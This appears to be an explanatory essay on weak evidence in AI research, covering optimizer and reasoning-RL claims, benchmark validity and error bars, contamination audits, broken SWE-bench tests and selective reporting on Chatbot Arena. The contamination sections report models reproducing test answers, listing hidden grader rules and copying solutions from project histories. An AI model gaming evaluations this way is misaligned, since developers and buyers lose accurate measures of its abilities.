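Later studies have challenged the finding that the speedup fades as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) uses a more careful rule to adjust each optimizer's settings to model size. With that rule, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, keep a speedup of around 1.4× over well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports speedups of 1.4× to 1.7× for Muon and 1.3× to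 1.7× for Soap across most training lengths.

The re-test may therefore have had a tuning problem of its own. Wen and colleagues estimated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and checked the estimate with a full search for AdamW. If the estimate was worse for Muon, the comparison would have favored the baseline this time. This is only a possible explanation, since the studies also differ in other ways. Another group that compared optimizers at the same time ranked one called Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to how much text each model processed between corrections.

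The new optimizers probably help, but by less than most of their inventors claimed and perhaps by more than the first careful re-test suggested. It took three large studies to reach even this tentative answer to a question that sounds simple, and all of them used models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

### Reasoning models and low starting scores

A similar problem affected research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. Many groups then tried to improve small, openly available models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

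Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They tested nine models with 20 seeds each. The seed affects the random choices a model makes as it writes. On two small mathematics tests, scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random those choices are, changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed them by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another.

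Many of the published gains were no bigger than this. The researchers therefore retested the models under one set-up, with suitable settings for each model and ten seeds on the smallest tests. The table gives the models' average scores on two editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Every model below the first row was made by giving the model in that row further reinforcement learning.

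| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. FastCuRL did better on the 2024 questions, but its gain on the 2025 questions was not significant, possibly because its developers had fitted their method too closely to the older test. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

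In the re-test, reinforcement learning still produced clear gains when researchers started from models without earlier reasoning training. One such model rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, although the version its developer had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, also worked well. OpenThinker, trained this way, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for its starting model.

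Chandak, Goel and Prabhu chose seven papers that had been popular on the social network X, some with hundreds of thousands of views, and checked how the researchers had scored their models before training them. In most of the papers, the starting model's score was well below the one its developer, the Qwen team at Alibaba, had published. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model does when tested properly.

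A model's starting score can be too low because the researchers phrase the questions in a format it doesn't expect, or because their software fails to recognize a correct answer. Training can then raise the score by teaching the model to present its answers in the expected form, even if it hasn't become better at mathematics. Chandak and colleagues point out that better prompts and settings could produce the same gain without training.

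A developer has an interest in publishing high scores for its own models, so Qwen's figures are not an ideal standard. Chandak and colleagues also compared the starting scores with standardized tests, including those by Hochlehnert and colleagues. This comparison helps, but the two studies are not entirely independent because Prabhu worked on both.

### Testing an explanation

The most surprising of the seven papers reported that a model got better at mathematics even when researchers rewarded its answers at random. If this held generally, it would be unclear what rewards contribute to reinforcement learning.

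Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested one possible explanation on a much simpler problem. They gave several learning algorithms a choice between two options with the same average reward, so an algorithm should have no reason to prefer either one. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from 1992, behaved as expected. GRPO, which many researchers use to train reasoning models, drifted toward whichever option the model had been more likely to choose at the start.

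Random rewards could therefore strengthen a model's existing tendencies. If a model already tends to use good methods on mathematics problems, its scores could rise even if the rewards taught it nothing about which answers are right. A two-option problem separates the algorithm from other possible causes of the improvement and takes very little compute to run, but it can't establish how much of the effect in a large language model comes from this bias.

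Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined several surprising claims in *Mirage or Method?*, including that models can improve when trained with random rewards and that training on a single example can work as well as training on a whole dataset. They found that these results depend heavily on whether the model was already good at that kind of task, while ordinary reinforcement learning worked more widely. The original observations were useful as exploration because they led researchers to look for the conditions behind them, but they were poor evidence for the general claim that accurate rewards don't matter.

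### The case for searching without a theory

The best argument for trying methods until one works is that this approach has succeeded before. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge this when they discuss the 2012 paper that made neural networks the leading method for recognizing images. The paper introduced several techniques at once without ablations, and researchers later found some of them unnecessary. But the result was so important, and the experiments so expensive, that delaying it for ablations might not have been worth it.

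Trying many methods continues to produce gains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. He also reported that three earlier models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement must therefore have come mostly from later training.

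These figures are strong evidence that companies are finding methods that work. They are weaker evidence that companies try methods unsystematically, because careful ablations could have produced the same progress. Lipton and Steinhardt note that many of the papers behind the success of neural networks were careful experiments, including studies of how to search for good settings.

Even when overall progress is obvious, it can be hard to tell what caused it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of publicly available training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

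Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than the 10²⁶ that Kaplan mentions. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They also think the newer designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which tests on small models would not show.

It is difficult to demand ablations at full scale, because a company can't repeat its largest training run twenty times, removing one component each time. It can run ablations on small models, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why these can mislead. Some methods help little or do harm in small models and become valuable only in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a design that improves efficiency by 1.1× in a small training run improves it by 4× in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that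 relied only on small ablations would reject it.

Cost is a weaker excuse in studies of small models. Lipton and Steinhardt thought that in many cases better experiments would take only a few extra days. A team that can train a new method at forty settings can usually use twenty of those runs to tune the baseline instead.

How much evidence a researcher needs also depends on the claim. To adopt a new recipe, a company only needs to know that the whole recipe beats its old one under the conditions where it will train. If two of the recipe's five changes are useless, the company wastes some effort but still gets a better model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, could reasonably train its Kimi K2 model with a version of Muon while academics were still arguing about how large the speedup was.

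A claim that Muon is generally faster than AdamW needs evidence from equally tuned runs with several seeds and models of different sizes. A claim about why it is faster also needs an experiment that could have turned out differently if the explanation were wrong. Engineers were right to use batch normalization even though there was no good evidence that it worked by reducing internal covariate shift.

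Knowing why a method works matters when conditions change. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimizer in shorter training runs, but Soap overtook it in longer ones. They suspect this is because Soap keeps a record of how much each correction has varied, which becomes more useful as training continues. If further tests confirmed this, a developer could predict which optimizer to use for a new model instead of running the comparison again.

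Defenders of the large companies can also say that the missing experiments exist but are secret. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the data. Some evidence suggests that companies hold back relevant measurements. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

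That evidence was about the pace of research, so it doesn't show that Anthropic runs good ablations on each new method. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it. A company's private experiments may well justify its own choice of method, but outsiders can't use them to check a public claim about why the method works.

The race has a fairly direct effect here, through secrecy rather than haste. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said laboratories usually keep secret how much computing power they use for training, for competitive reasons. He said that disclosing Anthropic's figures would hurt the company competitively, but that the subject had become too important to keep them private.

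Rivals do sometimes publish such data. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart of how the company's pretraining loss had fallen since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Charts like these can show outsiders how quickly the models improved, but not which of the many changes between models caused the improvement.

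## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Outsiders rarely see a company's training charts, so they mostly compare models by benchmark scores. People use these scores to argue that a model is better than a rival or can do a programmer's job, but a score can fail to support such a claim for several unrelated reasons.

### What the questions measure

A program could do well on the cow test just by detecting grass, and well-known benchmarks can have similar problems with construct validity. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, is meant to test multi-step reasoning. A model also has to understand the wording and get the arithmetic right, so a low score doesn't show which of the three it is bad at. The AIME competition doesn't allow calculators, so its questions involve convenient numbers, and a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle awkward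 ones.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well benchmark designers deal with such problems. The team searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out most of these, and 29 experts read the remaining 522. They kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

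Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" usually are. Only about two in five benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition of their target. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

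Many of these judgments were difficult. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. A missing definition also doesn't prove that a test is bad. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, and object mainly when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

Researchers can also check validity by comparing benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. Their scores should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

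### Too few questions

A valid test can still give a misleading score by chance. Suppose a model would get a share p of all possible questions of some kind right, and the benchmark contains n of them, chosen at random. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and p, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of the time, the score will be within two standard errors of p. For a model that gets half of 30 competition problems right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. The 95% interval is about ±18 points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. For a model that passes 75% of 500 coding tasks, the standard error is about 2 points and the interval is about ±4 points.

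Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely. Suppose model A passes 375 of the 500 tasks and model B passes 390, a lead of 3 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the lead would be 2.7 points, and the lead could easily be luck. But suppose that both models passed the same 360 tasks and both failed the same 95. They differ on only 45 tasks, of which B passed 30 and A passed 15. If b and c are the numbers that only B and only A passed, the standard error of the lead is

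√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

which here is 1.3 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so B is probably better. Pairing helps because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores together, which leaves the gap between them much the same. It wouldn't help if the tasks that one model passed had nothing to do with the tasks that the other passed.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which is called pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that researchers can also average over many answers to each question. If a model gets half the questions right on a 164-question test, the ordinary standard error is 4 points. Pairing and averaging together reduce the standard error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points. Both methods need the results for each question, so a reader who has only two headline percentages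 can't use them.

Many published rankings fail this kind of check. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant. According to a summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical reported standard errors are themselves 40% to 60% too small. A reported error of 2 points would then really be about 3.3 to 5 points.

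### Different working conditions

When a model works as an agent, it runs inside a scaffold, or harness, a program that gives the model tools, passes back the results and controls when the run ends. The benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

*SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents look for bugs in working software, runs each model in its native harness if it has one and in OpenAI's Codex if it doesn't. Grok 4.6 passed 59.0% of the 200 tasks in the Cursor harness, and Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5% in Codex. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 1.5-point gap could be due to chance, and swapping the harnesses might reverse it. The set-up makes sense for a buyer who will use each product as sold, but less sense for deciding which model is better.

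Time limits vary too. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with the time limits multiplied by 12, up to a maximum of 12 hours. Its score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from the official leaderboard, not from the developers' own tests. The report discloses this and leaves such reference scores out of its rankings, but someone who copied the numbers into a slide could easily leave out the disclosure.

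### Contamination

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked whether the training data of four base models included the questions used to test them. A base model has been pretrained but not trained further. Researchers usually test one by giving it a few solved examples and a new question, then cutting off anything it writes after its answer. In this study, the researchers let the models keep writing.

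ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and then wrote out the next four problems in order. It included the official solutions and even a misspelling, "examble". None of this text was in its prompt.

The researchers repeated the procedure on 20 benchmarks. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options or context, and the official answer. They did not count text that was already in the prompt, and they accepted no paraphrases. These rules make a lucky guess much less likely than in older methods, which ask a model to complete a question from its first half. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

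| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, but it is not necessarily the weakest of the four, because the adjustment also takes away credit for questions it could have answered without having seen them. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K questions that had not leaked and about 92% of those that had. If the unleaked questions were new to the model, memorization added only a few points.

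The questions that weren't counted as leaked may not have been new to ERNIE, because the strict rule misses any question that the model saw but didn't reproduce exactly. The researchers counted only 6.1% of HumanEval+ as leaked for ERNIE, although it uses the same problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and its own official solutions. So the study is very strong evidence that ERNIE trained on test answers, but it can't show how much this raised the score.

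A benchmark score also can't show that anyone at Baidu caused contamination on purpose. Bean and colleagues point out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. But Tencent's and DeepSeek's models leaked very little, so developers can apparently avoid most of it.

The same study looked for contamination after pretraining. The researchers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach, then had it list its instructions. The list included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests would check, although the instructions had not mentioned any. When the model solved 63 tasks normally, its output contained apparent hidden rules in nine, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, and some of the rules could have been good guesses, since textbooks give conventional vocal ranges.

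The researchers also ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on slightly altered versions of them. It passed 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered tasks. This gap is consistent with memorization, but the changes may simply have made the tasks harder. The study offers little evidence for the "accelerating" in its title, because Kimi is the only model it compares with a predecessor.

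### Wrong answer keys and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the best-known coding benchmark until faulty tests and contamination discredited it. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each task gives a model a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to change the code. The change counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests, which the model can't see. Many of these tests rejected correct work, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to each task, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 as a subset that it said "more reliably evaluates" models (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Developers soon began quoting the score whenever they released a leading model.

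In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

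The auditors chose hard tasks, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full 500. A model that relied only on the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task description omitted, apparently recalled from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some tasks, and Gemini could do so for one task from its identification number alone. GPT-5 was given the answers and had up to 15 turns to draw them out, so this procedure shows that the models had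 seen some of the tasks but not how often that helped them in an ordinary test.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that an audit suggested about 30% of the tasks were broken. A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with that many broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass, but models may also have remembered or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. A revised version has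 since been released, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it alongside the original.

A benchmark's tests can also be too lenient. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts from five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task description and wrote new tests for any that the code seemed to miss. The agent kept only tests that the official solution passed, and a second agent discarded tests that required more than the description did. *TestJack* found that 34.4% of the attempts failed at least one of the remaining tests. The average pass rate fell from 80.5% to 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified, from 51.4% to 36.4% on SWE-bench Pro, and from 45.7% to 25.8% on DeepSWE, whose designers had written their tests by hand to avoid this problem.

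This standard is demanding, since a single overlooked case fails an attempt. The official solution can't fail, because the agents discard any test it doesn't pass. Without a similar audit of professional programmers' code, it is hard to judge how bad a 34.4% failure rate is. But the answer keys contain errors in both directions, so nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a few points.

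### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* traces how quickly this happens. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K just over two years after the benchmark's release. On MATH, a set of competition problems from 2021, the best score rose from about 5% to over 90% by 2024. Earlier in 2026, Skuse gave 50% as the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of problems that go up to research level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

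A few errors in the answer key matter most when scores are near 100%. For a model that scores 97% on 500 questions, the formula gives a standard error of 0.8 points, but five wrong answers in the key could move the score by one point. Two models at 96% and 97% may differ only in how they answer the faulty questions.

### Whether rankings survive anyway

If these faults affect every model about equally, the scores will be wrong, but the better model will still rank higher. The best evidence that this can happen comes from image recognition.

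By 2019, researchers had been tuning their programs on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They followed the original procedure closely, taking photographs from the same website and the same period and giving paid workers the same labeling instructions. Every program did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. The program that had ranked first, with 82.9%, scored 72.2% and came third. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. Across all the programs, the new score was roughly

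1.11 × old score − 20.2 points.

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.11 points on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting their programs to the old photographs, the later programs' gains would have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were just a little harder, because they could recover the original scores almost exactly by choosing the easiest ones.

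*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) looked for overfitting in 120 contests run by Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. During a contest, entrants repeatedly see their scores on one part of the test data, while the final ranking uses another part that stays hidden until the end. Entrants who had overfitted, or adapted their programs to the visible part, would have scored lower on the hidden part. Even among the top entries, the drop was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Contests with larger drops usually had a faulty split between the two parts or very little test data, such as one with only 90 visible examples.

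This counts against the claim that competition makes reported results less reliable, since Kaggle contests are competitive too, and some attract tens of thousands of entries. But the contest rules probably helped keep the scores reliable. Only the hidden score decided the final ranking, so entrants gained nothing by fitting their programs to the visible one. A company that announces a score on a public benchmark is not then scored on a hidden test.

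The results also may not apply to language models. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) accepts both findings but argues that language models raise a new problem. Researchers who reused ImageNet's test set learned little more than a score each time, and they trained their programs on separate photographs, whereas a language model trained on web data may have read the test questions and their answers. The paper proposes treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model, and relying on a steady supply of new tasks from competitions. First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems in mathematics, takes a similar approach. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper worked at Kaggle, a competition platform with an interest in that solution, but the paper is right to distinguish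 reusing a test from training on it.

The evidence on language models is mixed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording benchmark questions lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. The test is only partial, because a model that has memorized an answer may still recognize the reworded question. In the contamination study above, HumanEval leakage ranged from 6.7% to 96.3% among models that buyers might well compare. A weakness that all models share can leave their ranking unchanged, but unequal exposure to the answers can change it, and outsiders seldom know how much exposure each model had.

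### Where race pressure enters

A benchmark gives a company a score to publish on launch day. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how SWE-bench Verified scores spread from launch posts to sales presentations and executive briefings. It cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs, who routinely used outside benchmark scores when choosing a model.

Companies sometimes publish scores they have reason to doubt. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the SWE-bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note about evidence of memorization. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. A company that left the score out while its rivals kept quoting theirs would probably look as if it had done badly, so each has a reason to keep reporting it. Both companies also quote internal tests. Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk of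 contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

Checking a benchmark brings much less reward. It takes skilled people a long time, and the benefits go to everyone, including competitors. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider describes auditing all of SWE-bench Pro, finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and getting no reply after reporting this to the maintainers. Competition doesn't prevent such work, since OpenAI paid for two large audits and published unflattering results about a benchmark it had helped to create. But Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks, which makes it harder for others to check or repair those tasks.

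Many of the faults have little to do with the race to AGI. The benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed came from conference papers, mostly academic research. Race pressure more plausibly affects how quickly companies adopt a benchmark and how long they keep quoting it. OpenAI had checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination when it recommended the test in February 2026, but it didn't publish its audit of the answer key until July, after the score had appeared in major product launches.

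## Choosing which scores to publish

Even with a sound benchmark and a correct answer key, a company can mislead people by running the test many times and publishing only the best score. Selective reporting doesn't require any false numbers. Anyone who reran the cow researchers' three published wins would get the same results, but readers wrongly assume that the published comparisons are typical.

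### The best of 27

Suppose a company builds 27 variants of a chatbot and enters them all in a public ranking. The variants are equally good, but each measured rating misses the true level by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 2σ too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

1 − 0.9772²⁷ = 0.46.

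On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is about 2σ above the true level. With σ = 10 rating points, the company can publish a rating about 20 points too high without improving anything.

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best rating | With σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 22 points |

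Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a limit on their number has to be strict to do much good.

Real variants usually differ in quality, so picking the top-rated one makes some sense. If their true levels also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated variant should appear about 28 points better than the average, with half of that lead due to luck.

New votes can separate the two. If a company picks a variant after 2,000 votes and the ranking then adds 2,000 new ones, roughly half of the excess due to luck disappears. After 18,000 new votes, only a tenth remains. A rating that uses only the new votes doesn't have this bias.

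### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking that started as an academic project in 2023 and now belongs to an organization called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Each of these contests is a battle. Some models face stronger opponents than others, so the organizers don't simply count wins. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability

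πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

The organizers find the model strengths that best fit the votes and convert them into ratings. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their battles, and a model rated 100 points above should win about 64%.

Companies advertised these ratings. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its model's Arena rating in the first paragraph of its announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). The lead could change within days. In November 2024, a Google model reached first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead back a day later. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that Google could hardly have retaken the lead so quickly without testing several variants at once.

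The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025. These included models' replies about their identity, which helped the researchers trace anonymous variants to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

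Arena didn't require a provider to release every variant it tested or to publish the scores of those it dropped. A company could therefore choose the best of many ratings, as in the example above. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. More variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation.

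They also tried the strategy on the real site, using models from Cohere, where many of them worked. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The first gap must be luck, since the models were the same. The second is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a difference that voters could notice.

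Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

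These prompts are useful for training because visitors often ask similar questions. About 7% of the prompts in December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using an OpenAI model as the judge.

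| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Arena data made the model better at answering Arena prompts but apparently not more knowledgeable. The researchers trained only one model on each mixture, so small differences in the table mean little.

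Their last complaint is about models that Arena stopped showing. Arena listed 47 as retired, but the researchers counted 205 that had almost vanished from battles. The Bradley–Terry model can compare two models that never met if both faced the same opponents under similar conditions. If visitors start asking more programming questions after a good programming model retires, its old rating will understate its ability. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order. Retirement affected open models somewhat more often than proprietary ones (nearly 90% versus 80%).

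Cohere had a stake in these findings. It had entered several models in Arena, and the study began after its staff noticed that one of them appeared in few battles. Singh and colleagues disclose this prominently.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies that the organizers favored large companies. It says that any provider could test as many variants as Arena had room for, and that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also says that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues reply that Cohere had tested no private variants before their experiment and that only some providers seemed to know about the option. Both accounts could be true, because a testing policy open to every provider still favors those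 that know how to use it.

The organizers' objection to the simulated 100-point gain is stronger. They pointed out that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. Their own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrived. A rough calculation supports that estimate. The sampling error of a rating after 3,000 votes is about 6 points, and the highest rating among 50 equal models should exceed their true level by 2.25 times that, or about 14 points. Ten variants would produce a 100-point gain only if their ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance would produce after that many votes.

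LMArena also objected that the researchers had left out the margins of error for the two identical Cohere models. The paper now includes these margins, which overlap, as they should for identical models. The overlap doesn't refute the researchers' point, because the best-of-many strategy depends on differences within the margin of error.

The organizers correctly noted that the training experiment's 112% improvement on ArenaHard doesn't mean a 112% improvement on Arena, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but the experiment measured improvement only on ArenaHard.

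The organizers also disputed the 8.8% share given for open-source models, because it omitted open-weight models such as Llama. They put the combined share of open-weight and open-source models at 40.9%. The paper now gives 29.7% for open-weight and 8.9% for fully open-source models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to the organizers' figure. The organizers acknowledged showing the best models more often and said they did so to make the site better for visitors.

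Arena announced that it would state explicitly that all providers may test several variants, and that it would mark retired models. It would also label a model's rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived after release if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. New votes are the right remedy, but a company could still test exactly ten variants and publish the best without the label. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

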